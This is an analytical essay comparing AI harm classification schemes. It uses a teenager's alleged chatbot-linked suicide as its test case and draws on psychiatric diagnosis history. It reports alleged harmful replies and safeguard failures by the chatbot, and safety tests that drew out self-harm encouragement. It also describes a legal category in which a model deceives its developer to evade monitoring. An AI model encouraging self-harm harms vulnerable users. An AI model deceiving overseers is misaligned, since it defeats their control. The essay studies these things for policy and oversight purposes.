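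Pittaras and McGregor expected such gaps. In their procedure, the annotator looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, checks which methods and failures others found there, and then uses expert knowledge to judge what probably happened. For Raine, those earlier cases might include a Belgian man's death in 2023 after he talked to a chatbot on the app Chai. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 505* lists GMF among the schemes applied to that death. The method helps annotators classify cases with little evidence, but one mistaken guess can influence the coding of every similar case after it. After annotators had covered about 12% of the database, roughly half of their labels were "known" and half were "potential".

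GMF is also weak on human decisions. The parents' amended lawsuit alleges that OpenAI twice loosened ChatGPT's rules for discussing suicide in the year before the death, according to a Wall Street Journal report included in the AI Incident Database's entry. Those changes may explain more about the death than the system's architecture does. Annotators can add new tags, but the scheme covers technical failures, so they would have to describe a company's decision as a faulty specification or leave it out.

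If Raine had been found in time and recovered, the goal, method and suspected failure recorded under GMF would be the same, because these causes don't depend on the outcome. GMF is therefore useful to an engineer who wants to fix the fault, but it can't be used to count deaths.

### Legal triggers in Europe, California and New York

None of the AI incident laws applied when Raine died, and he lived outside the European Union. Applying their definitions to the same facts still shows how a legal category works.

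The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" resembles the OECD's, and both use the phrase "directly or indirectly leads to". Sidhu and colleagues quote both definitions, which differ in the harms they cover. Under the Act, non-fatal harm to health must be serious, as must harm to property or the environment, and disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. The Act's definition omits harm to "communities", which the OECD's includes. Raine's death would clearly meet the Act's definition if the causal link holds.

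Even when a case meets the definition, the duty to report it depends on the kind of AI involved. Mengesha and colleagues describe two routes. Under Article 73, providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems report to national authorities. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" report to the EU's AI Office, but companies that deploy those models do not.

High-risk status depends mainly on what a system is intended to do, so a user's death does not make a general chatbot high-risk. Article 73 would therefore probably not apply to a case like Raine's. Article 55 would require OpenAI to report the death if GPT-4o counted as a systemic-risk model. If a small company had instead built a companion app on another developer's model, that company might not have to report anything under either article.

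Even before anyone dies, Measure 3.5 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires providers of systemic-risk models to collect and analyse relevant data as part of monitoring their models after release. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the measure does not specify how to analyse the data. Two providers with identical conversations on file could therefore count different things and both comply.

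California's SB 53 has a much narrower list. A "critical safety incident" is any one of the following:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

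Nobody alleges that anyone stole ChatGPT's weights or that the chatbot deceived OpenAI. A single death also falls short of the catastrophic harm that Mengesha and colleagues understand the law to cover. The only plausible argument is over loss of control, since a lawyer might say that a chatbot that gets past its own safeguards is out of control. But the family alleges that OpenAI could see what was happening and could have ended the conversations but chose not to, which suggests that the company still had control.

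Raine's death would therefore almost certainly fall outside SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which uses the same definition and takes effect in 2027. Both laws are meant to warn governments about catastrophes and apply to only a few developers, so a legislator would learn almost nothing about deaths linked to chatbots from a count of critical safety incidents.

The death can still have legal consequences. The claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* are for product liability, negligence and other wrongs that don't depend on any AI statute. "Design defect" and "failure to warn" are also categories of cause, but they attribute the death to something a company did or failed to do, while GMF would attribute it to a property of the software.

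### Content and capabilities

A content classification labels what an AI system produces. A reply that gives a method of suicide would get the same label whether the user was a novelist, a safety tester or a boy in danger. The AIR 2024 taxonomy is largely a content classification, because its categories come from rules about what AI systems may be used to produce or do.

Mengesha and colleagues use a similar unit when they count conversations. They write each monitoring question in four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count, and over what period. In their question about self-harm, the event is a conversation in which a chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

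Under that question, the things counted are Raine's conversations, of which there may be many, rather than his death. A conversation counts just as much if nobody came to harm, and three of the 12 matching entries for 2025 were reports of safety tests that had drawn out such responses. A death would not count if the chatbot had responded well throughout.

The unit being classified matters in this lawsuit because OpenAI's figure of more than 100 suggestions to seek help and the family's examples of harmful replies could both be accurate. A coder who labelled each message separately would record both kinds of reply, but one who had to give the whole exchange a single label would need a rule for how many good replies, if any, offset a bad one.

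The same method can be used to count harms. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a question about teenagers who died by suicide with a language model's assistance. On his parents' account, Raine's case would be one full match. An adult's death or a teenager's attempt would be only a partial match.

Capability classifications apply less directly to the case because they sort models by what they can do, whether or not they have done it to anyone. The EU's systemic-risk status, which the law gives to the most capable general-purpose models, is mostly a classification of this kind. Raine's death could be evidence that a model can hold a long, intimate conversation and supply dangerous information during it, but a list of capabilities would not include the death itself.

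SB 53 distinguishes an incident from a capability by where the behaviour occurs. Its definition of an incident excludes deception that a tester deliberately elicits, which is evidence of what the model can do, but the same deception in ordinary operation can be reportable. A regulator would therefore need to know where the behaviour happened, even though an evaluator looking at the same behaviour would not.

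Other schemes sort the desirable properties of a system. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) summarises one drafted by the US standards agency NIST as having three groups: technical design attributes, socio-technical attributes and guiding principles for trustworthiness. Someone could use it to ask which property ChatGPT lacked, but not to record that a person had died.

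### The results compared

The table applies each scheme to the facts as Raine's parents allege them. The last column shows whether each scheme would count the case if he had come close to death but escaped unhurt.

| Scheme | Included? | Category for this case | What it classifies | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm Framework | Yes, if the direct link holds | Tangible harm event: physical health or safety | Harm | Yes, under a separate label |
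| Goals, Methods and Failures | Yes | Chatbot; transformer; possible generalization failure | Cause | Yes, because the database admits them |
| OECD definition and monitor | Yes | AI incident: physical (death) and psychological | Harm | As hazards, not incidents |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Probably not, unless the system is high-risk | Serious incident: death | Legal trigger | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Only if the model has systemic risk | Serious incident: death | Legal trigger, which depends on a capability category | No |
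| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Almost certainly not | None | Legal trigger | Only for some deception by a model |
| Self-harm question from Mengesha and colleagues | Yes, as conversations | Encouraging or failing to discourage self-harm | Content | Yes, because no injury is necessary |

Some of these differences are only in wording. CSET's "event" and "issue" correspond closely to the OECD's "incident" and "hazard", and a researcher could convert most entries from one pair of terms to the other. AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, requires a "sudden" event in its definition. Raine's conversations went on for months, but his death was sudden enough to qualify, so this requirement would not exclude his case.

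Schemes can still differ in scope when they use the same words. The EU and the OECD would both call this death a harm to health, but whether EU law requires it to be reported depends on the type of system or model. SB 53 and RAISE exclude it because of its scale and the way it happened. A database can accommodate many of these differences by recording facts such as the number of deaths, the product's intended use and the model behind it. A lawyer could then work out which laws apply, and do so again if a legislature changed a threshold. If the database recorded only "serious incident: yes", nobody could recover those facts from it.

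The schemes differ more deeply in purpose. A reader who knows that someone died still cannot tell what technical failure occurred, or vice versa. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* describes the CSET scheme as classifying harms relevant to public policy, and GMF as covering the technological and process factors behind an incident. AIAAIC's own harm taxonomy, which more than 25 volunteers helped to develop, has nine main categories and 69 subcategories. It is for a wider audience, and is meant partly to help members of the public recognise and report harms. Abercrombie and colleagues argue that most earlier schemes served practitioners and governments. A better translation table could not convert one of these classifications into another, because each requires information that the others do not collect.

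The standard of proof can change which cases a scheme includes. Suppose a court found that ChatGPT had not caused Raine's death. The count of conversations would not change, and the AI Incident Database could keep its entry unchanged because its rule covers alleged harm. A CSET coder would have to remove the death as a harm event, though the chatbot's replies might still qualify as an issue. The OECD would have to decide whether a contribution too weak for legal liability still counts as "indirectly" leading to harm.

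## Choosing between one classification and several linked ones

Anyone building a classification of AI harms has to decide early whether to write one scheme for everybody or link several separate ones. A single scheme is difficult because people who count deaths and engineers who look for faults need different information about a case such as Adam Raine's death. But a reader who asks whether privacy harms are rising needs "privacy" to mean the same thing in every case.

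### The case for one scheme

If two databases use the same categories and the same rule for what counts as one incident, a researcher can compare their counts or pool them. A company that operates in several countries can also investigate a failure once and report it everywhere in the same terms.

The EU and U.S. governments have made this argument. Their Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) calls shared terminologies and taxonomies "essential" for making their approaches to AI risk management work together. The two sides proposed common definitions of terms such as "risk" and "harm", and a joint tracker of AI risks based partly on incident data. They did not propose a common law, and accepted that they might disagree about who should assess risks and which measures should be compulsory.

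The Council then produced a glossary, the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. The first edition defined 65 terms, and the second added 13 and amended 24. A shared definition of "deep fake" helps lawyers and engineers on both sides, but a coder can't use it to decide whether to file a fake sexual image of a pupil under privacy, discrimination or sexual abuse. Outsiders sent 34 contributions on the first edition, but 24 of the 65 terms received no comments. The Council's experts took this as evidence of an emerging consensus, but with so few responses, it could also mean that nobody cared much about those terms.

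### The case for several

The AI Incident Database deliberately hosts several taxonomies. Sidhu and colleagues explain that it was designed on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, so none of the taxonomies is official. The drawback is that no taxonomy covers the full database, so a trend in any of them may partly reflect which incidents people have coded.

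Sidhu and colleagues defend this arrangement for taxonomies but not for legal definitions. Conflicting legal duties cause friction, so governments must eventually reconcile the definitions behind them. Taxonomies can differ because a database can store several answers about the same event. In practice, taxonomies and legal definitions are harder to separate, since a dispute over an incident's category under the EU AI Act is also a dispute over its reporting deadline.

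The distinction still suggests that builders should agree on what counts as an event, and how many times to count it, before they agree on shared categories. If two databases treat near misses differently, readers can't compare their totals even if the categories are identical.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) tried to make AI harm classifications coherent so they could identify which risks companies and governments should set limits for. They tried both compiling the existing taxonomies and picking from them, but gave up. They concluded that the differences were not simply mistakes, because people in different positions see different risks in the same behaviour. When a model makes up facts, for example, its developer may see an obstacle to sales, while a firm that builds on the model worries about training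 data it can't inspect. A user may come to rely on false answers, and a news organisation may fear a loss of public trust.

Raman and colleagues retreated only partly from the idea of a standard taxonomy. They acknowledged its "immense benefits" for comparing risk assessments, and they had to choose eight risk categories of their own before they could recommend any limits. Their example is also compatible with a common record, because all four parties are concerned with the same behaviour and a database could link it to four different harms.

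Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024) argue in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* that general taxonomies are too broad to use in particular sectors, whose norms and values can conflict with those of society at large. They want people in each sector to help adapt a taxonomy for local use. When they did this for education, they got a clearer view of how AI harms intensify in places of learning. Because they started from a leading general taxonomy, their argument supports adapting a shared taxonomy to each sector more than it supports building a new one for each.

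### Four classifications in psychiatry

Psychiatry also uses a mixture of classifications. *Do We Need a Novel Framework for Classifying Psychopathology?* (Rief, Hofmann and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers from several rival camps, compares the ICD and the DSM with newer alternatives. The ICD has to supply health statistics for WHO's 194 member states, and in most countries a diagnosis also entitles a patient to particular treatments. The DSM covers much the same disorders, but it dominates research and is more influenced by American law and health insurance.

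Dissatisfaction with both manuals led to the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), which the US National Institute of Mental Health launched in 2009. The manuals' symptom-based diagnoses revealed little about causes and poorly predicted how patients would respond to treatment. RDoC organises research around functions that everyone has, such as responding to threats or learning from rewards, rather than around a list of disorders. Researchers measure these functions at levels ranging from genes and brain circuits to behaviour and patients' own reports.

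The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) starts from statistics on which symptoms occur together. Individual symptoms are at the bottom of its hierarchy, and six broad groups, called spectra, are near the top. A patient gets a profile of severity scores instead of a yes-or-no diagnosis.

Neither RDoC nor HiTOP could replace the ICD soon. RDoC can't yet be used to answer questions about health budgets or differences between cultures. Most of the evidence for HiTOP comes from white, Western samples, and studies of whether clinicians find it useful have had mixed results. Governments also want their health statistics to stay comparable over time.

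Rival approaches have nevertheless influenced the official scheme. For personality disorders, the ICD-11 adopted a model based on severity and traits, similar in approach to HiTOP. The ICD-11 also kept the category of borderline personality disorder as a concession to some interested groups.

Having several schemes makes work harder for people who have to use more than one. A clinician who assesses a patient with HiTOP may still need an ICD code to be paid, so a tool converts high HiTOP scores into codes from the US version of the ICD. The conversion discards much of the detail that made HiTOP attractive. A health ministry that counts patients by the ICD faces a similar problem when it reads a clinical trial that recruited patients by DSM criteria.

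Psychiatrists can tolerate having several classifications because the common statistics are based on the ICD, whatever else researchers and clinicians use. AI harm has many specialised classifications, but none is the basis for common statistics.

### One foundation, several lists

The ICD-11 also combines one scheme with several. *Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure* (Chute and Çelik, 2022) describes earlier revisions as little more than tables of terms and codes. For the ICD-11, WHO built a network of about 70,000 concepts, called the Foundation, from which it derives its working lists.

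A concept in the Foundation can have several parents; stomach cancer, for example, comes under both cancers and digestive diseases. In an example from WHO, tuberculosis meningitis is both an infection and a brain disease. Each concept also has a definition and a permanent identifier.

Statistics need a stricter arrangement, because if stomach cancer counted under both headings, the totals would exceed the number of patients. WHO therefore derives what it calls linearizations, which are lists for particular uses. The method has four steps:

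1. Choose a use, such as mortality statistics or primary care.
2. Pick one parent for each concept, so that it has exactly one place in the list.
3. Cut the hierarchy off at a suitable depth. More detailed concepts stay in the Foundation, "below the shoreline", and coders can add the detail with extra codes.
4. Add "other specified" and "unspecified" categories wherever they make sense, so that every case has a place.

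Another list can put the same conditions under different parent categories. Dermatologists can arrange skin conditions in their own way, and a computer can still match their categories to the main list through the shared identifiers.

WHO chooses a category's parent mainly by cause, but a condition that could reasonably go in two places stays where earlier revisions put it. For example, when someone suggested moving eye injuries to the chapter on eyes, WHO kept them with the other injuries. Software can still show a category in grey under its other headings, so an eye specialist will find eye injuries in the eye chapter too. WHO also states that including a condition in the Foundation does not mean endorsing it, so the Foundation can include disputed concepts.

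Some cases need more than one code. When a surgeon accidentally punctures an organ, the coder records the injured organ, the operation and the accidental puncture. An AI incident divides in much the same way, into the damage, the system involved and what went wrong. But death statistics count only one cause per death, so WHO has coders select the disease or injury that began the chain of events leading to death.

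This took a lot of work. WHO used 19 advisory groups, with between a dozen and more than twenty experts in each group and its subgroups. It also planned formal definitions that computers could reason with, but did not finish them. By 2022, just over 3,000 concepts had them, roughly 4% of the Foundation.

### A small version for AI harms

A builder can use the same design at a smaller size. The table shows a foundation with six entries and invented counts for 100 incidents. Two lists draw on the foundation, one of harms for a public database and one of causes for developers.

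| Entry | Incidents | Parents in the foundation | Place in the harm list | Place in the developers' list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot encourages self-harm | 10 | Physical injury; unsafe reply | Physical injury | Unsafe reply |
| Sexual deepfake of a real person | 40 | Psychological harm; privacy violation; deliberate misuse | Psychological harm | Deliberate misuse |
| Fraud with a cloned voice | 30 | Financial loss; deliberate misuse | Financial loss | Deliberate misuse |
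| Model leaks personal data | 5 | Privacy violation; security fault | Privacy violation | Security fault |
| Loan refused because of ethnicity | 5 | Financial loss; discrimination; model error | Discrimination | Model error |
| Wrongful arrest after a false face match | 10 | Loss of liberty; model error | Loss of liberty | Model error |

Both lists add up to 100. The harm list has 5 privacy incidents, but a search of the foundation for every entry with a privacy parent finds 45. Both numbers are correct, and readers can see from the table that the difference is 40 deepfakes, which would include the images of students in Bologna.

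A school authority could draw a third list from the same foundation. It might divide deepfakes according to whether a pupil made them, and put voice fraud under "other". That would meet much of Kennedy and Vargas Campos's demand, and the school figures would still feed into national ones. But if teachers and police meant different things by "harassment", they would need two entries for it, because a shared identifier is useful only when people agree on its definition.

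The builder also needs a rule for incidents that fit several entries. Suppose a thief uses data leaked by a model to clone a woman's voice and empty her bank account. A coder following WHO's rule for deaths would count the incident once, under the leak that started the chain of events, and record the fraud as an extra code. A consumer agency might prefer to count it as fraud. Either rule can work if everyone who contributes to the same total follows it.

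A builder with one kind of user and one question does not need a foundation, and a single list takes less work and is easier to apply. The extra work becomes worthwhile when two groups need to count the same incidents differently.

Some of the raw material already exists. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues sources of risk from general-purpose AI and is in the public domain so that writers of standards can copy it. An item may belong to several categories, and readers can choose their own taxonomy; the paper includes one as an example. But without agreed rules for deriving lists from the catalogue, two organisations could easily produce incompatible ones.

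### Building a crosswalk

Most AI schemes have no common foundation, so comparing them requires a crosswalk, a table that translates the categories of one scheme into those of another. For each category in the first scheme, the person making the table looks for the nearest category in the second and records how the two relate:

- **Exact:** both cover the same cases, so a count can move in either direction.
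- **Broader:** the second category covers all the cases in the first and some others, so a count can move into it but not back.
- **Narrower:** the second category covers only some of the cases in the first, so someone has to reread the cases to divide them.
- **Partial:** each category covers some cases that the other does not, so rereading is again necessary.
- **None:** the second scheme has no counterpart.

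W3C's *SKOS Reference*, a web standard for recording such links, provides for exact, close, broad, narrow and related matches. It has no label for partial overlap, so a crosswalk that uses it should include a note on which cases overlap. Mapping Commons' *How to pick the right mapping predicates*, a practical guide, reserves "related" for things of different kinds, such as an apple and an apple tree. A technical fault and the injury it causes are related in this sense, so adding their counts together would be a mistake.

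Labels are a poor guide to these relations. Mapping Commons points out that "apple" may mean a fruit in one database and a cultivated variety in another, so mappers should find out what the original authors intended. AI schemes have the same problem. The "risk source" in Gipiškis and colleagues' scheme corresponds to the "risk" in the MIT Repository, so matching the words alone would link the wrong entries.

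Linking classifications carefully takes time. Mapping Commons estimates that a person needs 10 to 100 seconds to check a machine-made match when a few errors are acceptable, as in a search tool. Each match takes 10 to 30 minutes when errors could endanger patients. At that slower rate, finding one match for each of the 70 subcategories in Eticas's taxonomy would take about 12 to 35 hours. Doing this for all 18 frameworks that Eticas links to its taxonomy would take 210 to 630 hours.

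### How errors compound

Linking every pair of the 74 lists in the MIT Repository would require 2,701 crosswalks. Linking each list to one central scheme would require only 74, and users could still compare any two lists through that scheme. But each comparison would then depend on two crosswalks, and both may contain errors.

If each table places 90% of cases correctly and the errors are independent, 81% of cases come through two tables correctly (0.9 × 0.9), and 73% come through three. Often the errors are not independent, and the result can be worse.

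Suppose a police database has 100 sexual deepfakes, and 90 of them belong under "privacy violation" in the central scheme. That category contains 1,000 cases from many sources, of which 900 belong under "data breach" in a regulator's scheme. The number of deepfakes that are data breaches could be zero, because the 100 privacy cases that are not data breaches could include all 90 deepfakes. Multiplying the two 90% rates would still suggest 81. The true number can't be worked out from the tables linking the schemes, so someone has to classify a sample of the original cases directly under the regulator's scheme.

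Under W3C's standard, exact matches carry over from one table to the next, but close matches do not, because of the risk of "compound errors". If A closely matches B and B closely matches C, software that follows the standard can't conclude that A closely matches C.

Broader matches can also support a conclusion if each category falls entirely within the next. If all sexual deepfakes are privacy violations and all privacy violations are rights violations, then all sexual deepfakes are rights violations. W3C's standard lets software infer that the last category lies somewhere above the first, and Mapping Commons' *Applying Chaining Rules* goes further by treating broad and narrow matches as holding across the whole chain. But going up to a broad category and then down to a narrow one, as in the police example, doesn't show how the first and last categories are related.

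*OxO2* (2025) describes a tool of the same name that applies chaining rules automatically to derive new mappings. The new mappings follow logically from the ones people put in, so one mistaken exact match can still lead to many mistaken conclusions.

### Existing links between AI schemes

The two vocabularies that Golpayegani and colleagues built for the EU AI Act come closest to the ICD-11's design. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) sets out what to record about a use of AI and its risks, and the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) supplies terms for recording it. Both are machine-readable, whereas the MIT Repository provides its taxonomies as spreadsheets. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) vocabulary for data protection has absorbed both. Within it, *AI Technology Concepts* contains the general concepts, and a separate extension adds those from the Act. In principle, another jurisdiction's rules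 could have their own extension to the same general concepts.

They cover less than this design would allow. Golpayegani and colleagues modelled the Act's rules for AI systems but left out its rules for general-purpose models, under which OpenAI might have to report a death like Raine's. The European standards that will spell out the Act's requirements were not ready, so the team used international standards instead. A shared format helps computers exchange labels, but it does not ensure that two people would label the same incident the same way.

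Companies are more likely to encounter crosswalks between sets of rules. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, compares the EU AI Act with a voluntary framework from the US agency NIST and with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Many existing crosswalks match the three clause by clause, and Dhiman argues that this makes the rules look interchangeable. A company can earn an ISO certificate for its management processes without showing that a particular product meets the Act. Whether a system is high-risk under the Act also depends largely on whether its intended purpose is on a list, while under NIST's framework the company assesses risk in context. A credit-scoring system could therefore be high-risk under the Act even if the company assesses its risk as low.

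Dhiman proposes that companies keep one set of safeguards and evidence, arranged in eight areas, but record each framework's risk classification separately. This avoids forcing an exact match between frameworks where none exists. Nobody has yet tested the scheme in long-term field studies, and it will need regular updates because rules change. In May 2026, for example, EU negotiators agreed to delay the AI Act's rules for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Because the scheme maps duties and safeguards rather than harms, it can't convert one database's count of harms into another's.

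Eticas's links are more useful for counting because they separate exact matches from weaker ones. An auditor could combine counts of personal data leaks across classifications, because those categories match exactly. Worse outcomes among protected groups have only weaker links, so the auditor would have to reread those cases before combining any totals.

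## Writing categories that different people apply the same way

Crosswalks and shared lists are useful only if the people who apply a category put the same cases in it. In the 1960s psychiatrists had reason to suspect that they did not. Little (1969), in *Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry*, reported that, after adjustment for age, first hospital admissions for schizophrenia were about 50% more frequent in the United States than in England and Wales, while those for manic-depressive psychosis were nine times more frequent in England and Wales. A real difference of that size could have been a clue to what causes the two illnesses. But a similar difference in lung disease had arisen because American doctors were diagnosing emphysema and British doctors chronic bronchitis in patients with the same condition.

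### The US-UK Diagnostic Project

The 1970 comparison of New York and London hospitals was part of the US-UK Diagnostic Project, which set out to learn whether the patients themselves differed or only their diagnoses did. According to Barry Gurland, one of its researchers, the project interviewed hospital patients aged 20 to 59 in a semi-structured format, where the interviewer must cover a fixed set of topics but can freely ask follow-up questions.

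John Cooper and colleagues compared consecutive admissions to an American state hospital and an English one. When the project's own staff made the diagnoses, the two groups of patients looked more alike than they did in the hospitals' records. Some real differences between the patients remained, so diagnostic habits explained much of the gap between the records but not all of it. Gurland's summary attributes the gap to differing criteria without this qualification.

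Robert Kendell and colleagues showed the project's videotaped interviews with eight patients, three American and five English, to large audiences of psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles. The two groups disagreed sharply about some of the patients. American psychiatrists used "schizophrenia" for part of what British psychiatrists called depressive illness, and for substantial parts of what they called mania, neurotic illness and personality disorder.

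Two clinicians can disagree because they learned different things about a patient (information variance) or because they apply different rules to the same facts (criterion variance). *Comparison of facility and research diagnoses in first-admission psychotic patients* (1994) examined both as explanations for conflicting diagnoses among 223 patients. Kendell's tapes removed information variance, since everyone saw the same interview. People who classify AI incidents can do the same by giving two coders identical news reports. If the coders still disagree, the category or their training needs to be improved. If they disagree only when each looks for their own evidence, the rules for searching need to be improved.

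People can agree on a definition and still apply it differently. Little describes a 1968 study in which American and British psychiatrists ranked the signs of schizophrenia in a similar order of importance. The psychiatrists found it easier to agree on what the illness was like than on which patients had it. A committee that approves the wording of an AI harm category may still disagree about most cases.

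Coders can also agree because someone else's opinion swayed them. In another study that Little reports, psychiatrists listened to an interview with a mentally healthy person after hearing that two eminent colleagues considered him psychotic. Fifteen diagnosed psychosis, ten diagnosed a neurosis or character disorder, and none thought he was healthy. In a comparison group that wasn't told this, nobody diagnosed psychosis. Coders should therefore choose a label before they see anyone else's. Annotators using the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme may be swayed in the same way when they look up the labels on similar incidents.

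### From paragraphs to criteria

The first two editions of the DSM described each disorder in a short paragraph, and clinicians judged how closely a patient resembled it. Hasin (2003), in *Classification of Alcohol Use Disorders*, notes that clinicians found this easy to use, but studies in the 1960s linked the lack of specific criteria to unreliable diagnosis. The second edition defined depressive neurosis as an "excessive" reaction to an inner conflict or a loss. Nesse and Stein (2012), in *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology*, ask whether depression after the death of a favourite cat is excessive. Psychiatrists would disagree, and the manual gave them no way to settle it.

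In 1972 John Feighner and colleagues in St. Louis published explicit criteria for about a dozen psychiatric conditions. Their rule for alcoholism, which Hasin describes, sorted a long list of symptoms into four groups: physical effects of heavy drinking, loss of control, antisocial behaviour, and guilt or damaged relationships. A definite diagnosis required at least one symptom in each of three groups. The criteria also allowed the answer "undiagnosed psychiatric illness". According to Surís and colleagues, the St. Louis group found that it applied to as many as a third of their cases.

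Robert Spitzer's Research Diagnostic Criteria, which built on Feighner's, simplified the rule for alcoholism to any three symptoms from a list of 18. His team also wrote a semi-structured interview so that clinicians would gather similar information before applying the criteria. Agreement improved for most diagnoses and was extremely high for alcoholism.

Precise criteria can make a category look well founded even when nobody has explained why it should exist. The third edition of the DSM, in 1980, brought such criteria into ordinary practice. It also divided alcoholism into "abuse" and "dependence", but Hasin found no published rationale for the division or for how the manual allocated symptoms to its subcategories. The 1987 revision redrew the boundary based on a published theory of dependence.

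### How criteria work

A *required feature* is one that every case must have. The 1980 manual required either tolerance (needing more alcohol to get the same effect) or withdrawal symptoms for a diagnosis of alcohol dependence. Later editions still listed both but required neither.

A category defined by "any n of m" features can include cases with little in common. Under Spitzer's rule of three symptoms from 18, six people could all qualify as alcoholics without any two of them sharing a symptom. Two cases that each have n features from a list of m must share at least 2n − m of them, so any two people who meet the rule for depression, five symptoms from nine, share at least one. For three of 18 the result is negative, so no overlap is required. Feighner's version required more overlap, because any two patients had to have at least two of the four symptom groups in common. A category's writer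 can make its cases more alike by raising n, shortening the list or adding a required feature.

A *threshold* sets the number, severity or duration that a category requires. The 1980 criteria for alcohol abuse required at least a month of problems, and the 1994 criteria for dependence required the symptoms to occur within the same 12 months. Clinicians can check a date more easily than they can judge whether a reaction is "excessive". But the line is partly arbitrary, because a patient just short of a month may be no less ill than one who has just reached it.

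An *exclusion* removes cases that would otherwise qualify. The DSM's fourth edition generally ruled out a diagnosis of major depression in the two months after the death of a loved one, unless the symptoms were unusual or extreme. According to Nesse and Stein, some critics wanted to extend the exclusion to other terrible events, because grief is not the only normal reason for despair. Others wanted to remove it, because depression after a death looks much like any other depression and a single exception is inconsistent. Nesse and Stein concede that removing it would make diagnosis more reliable, but object that doing so would classify ordinary bereavement as a mental disorder.

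A *precedence rule* decides which category wins when a case fits two. *Is schizophrenia disappearing?*, an essay on the history of the diagnosis, reports that the 1980 DSM reversed the traditional order by letting symptoms of depression and mania rule out schizophrenia. In 1981, under the ICD, Norway's health director was still advising doctors to give schizophrenic symptoms more weight. A patient with both kinds of symptom could therefore have been diagnosed with schizophrenia in Oslo and a mood disorder in New York. Two AI harm databases with identical definitions could also report different trends if one classified sexual deepfakes primarily as privacy violations and the other primarily as psychological harm.

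Precedence rules can also spread disagreement from one category to another. From 1987, clinicians could diagnose alcohol abuse only in someone who did not meet the criteria for dependence. Two clinicians who disagreed about whether a heavy drinker was dependent would therefore often disagree about abuse too, even if they had recorded the same symptoms of abuse. Hasin reports that agreement on abuse was markedly lower than on dependence, and that it improved when researchers diagnosed abuse independently of dependence. At least some of the disagreement therefore came from the rule rather than from the criteria for abuse.

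Clinicians do not always follow written criteria. *Attitudes of mental health clinicians toward perceived inaccuracy of a schizophrenia diagnosis* reports that over half of clinicians surveyed said they had diagnosed schizophrenia in someone who did not meet the DSM's criteria. Criteria also leave room for judgement, even when doctors have the same information. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) gave written cases to 1,038 doctors in 19 countries that use the ICD's tenth revision. Two doctors reading the same case agreed only about 55% of the time.

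### What psychiatry gave up for agreement

Nordgaard, Sass and Parnas (2012), in *The psychiatric interview*, argue that better agreement was almost the only reason psychiatrists gave for the new diagnostic criteria. To illustrate the drawback, they describe a 27-year-old man who was interviewed twice. In the first interview, he was read fixed questions and said no when asked whether he had ever had thoughts put into his head. His answers led to a diagnosis of major depression. In the second, a psychiatrist let him describe his racing thoughts and asked for more detail. He then said that some of them seemed to come from God, which suggested a disorder related to schizophrenia.

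One case cannot establish how often this happens, and Nordgaard and colleagues were arguing for the conversational method. But the example shows how two interviewers using the fixed questions could agree perfectly and both miss the same thing. An incident form with only tick boxes has the same weakness. Keeping a written account of each incident with its codes lets someone notice a kind of harm that the form's designers did not foresee.

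The new criteria also exposed how much disorders overlap. Montero-Espinoza attributes part of this overlap to symptoms, such as insomnia, that appear in the criteria for several disorders. Surís and colleagues add that reported overlap rose sharply after the 1987 edition dropped its precedence rules, because clinicians could now give the same patient two diagnoses where the old rules had allowed one. Nesse and Stein argue that the criteria revealed many of these problems rather than causing them. This is a good reason to let people who code AI incidents record several harms for each one.

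The DSM's fourth edition warned readers not to assume that its disorders had absolute boundaries or that everyone with the same diagnosis was alike. Nesse and Stein doubt that such warnings do much good, because a checklist with a name at the top encourages people to think of a distinct disease. A chart of AI incidents by category could easily encourage people to think of each category as a distinct kind of harm.

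In 2003 Kendell, who had worked on the videotape study, and the psychiatrist Assen Jablensky proposed separating validity from usefulness. On their account, a category defined by symptoms is valid if a natural boundary, a "zone of rarity" with few cases, separates it from its neighbours. A category can also be valid if it is defined by a more basic feature, such as a known biological abnormality. A category is useful if knowing that a case belongs to it helps people judge what will happen next, what treatment might work or what else to look for. They thought many psychiatric diagnoses were useful, although few had proved valid.

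This standard is also more realistic for AI harms. There may be no clear boundary between manipulation by a chatbot and ordinary persuasion, but a manipulation category would still be useful if the same change to a model's training reduced most of the cases in it.

### Deciding what counts as one incident

Coders need a rule for what counts as one AI incident before they apply any categories. Without that rule, two coders may divide the same news reports into different numbers of incidents, leaving them no common list of cases on which to compare their classifications.

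*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) draws on more than 750 incidents to explain why such a rule is hard to write. Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm became part of the decisions. The harm also continued after the accusations, as families faced severe financial burdens and many children went into foster care.

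Some incidents repeat almost exactly. A translation system can make the same offensive mistake for thousands of people, and an official investigation may group many car crashes together without the details needed to tell them apart. Editors can group the repeats as "variants", but someone still has to decide how similar two events must be to count as variants.

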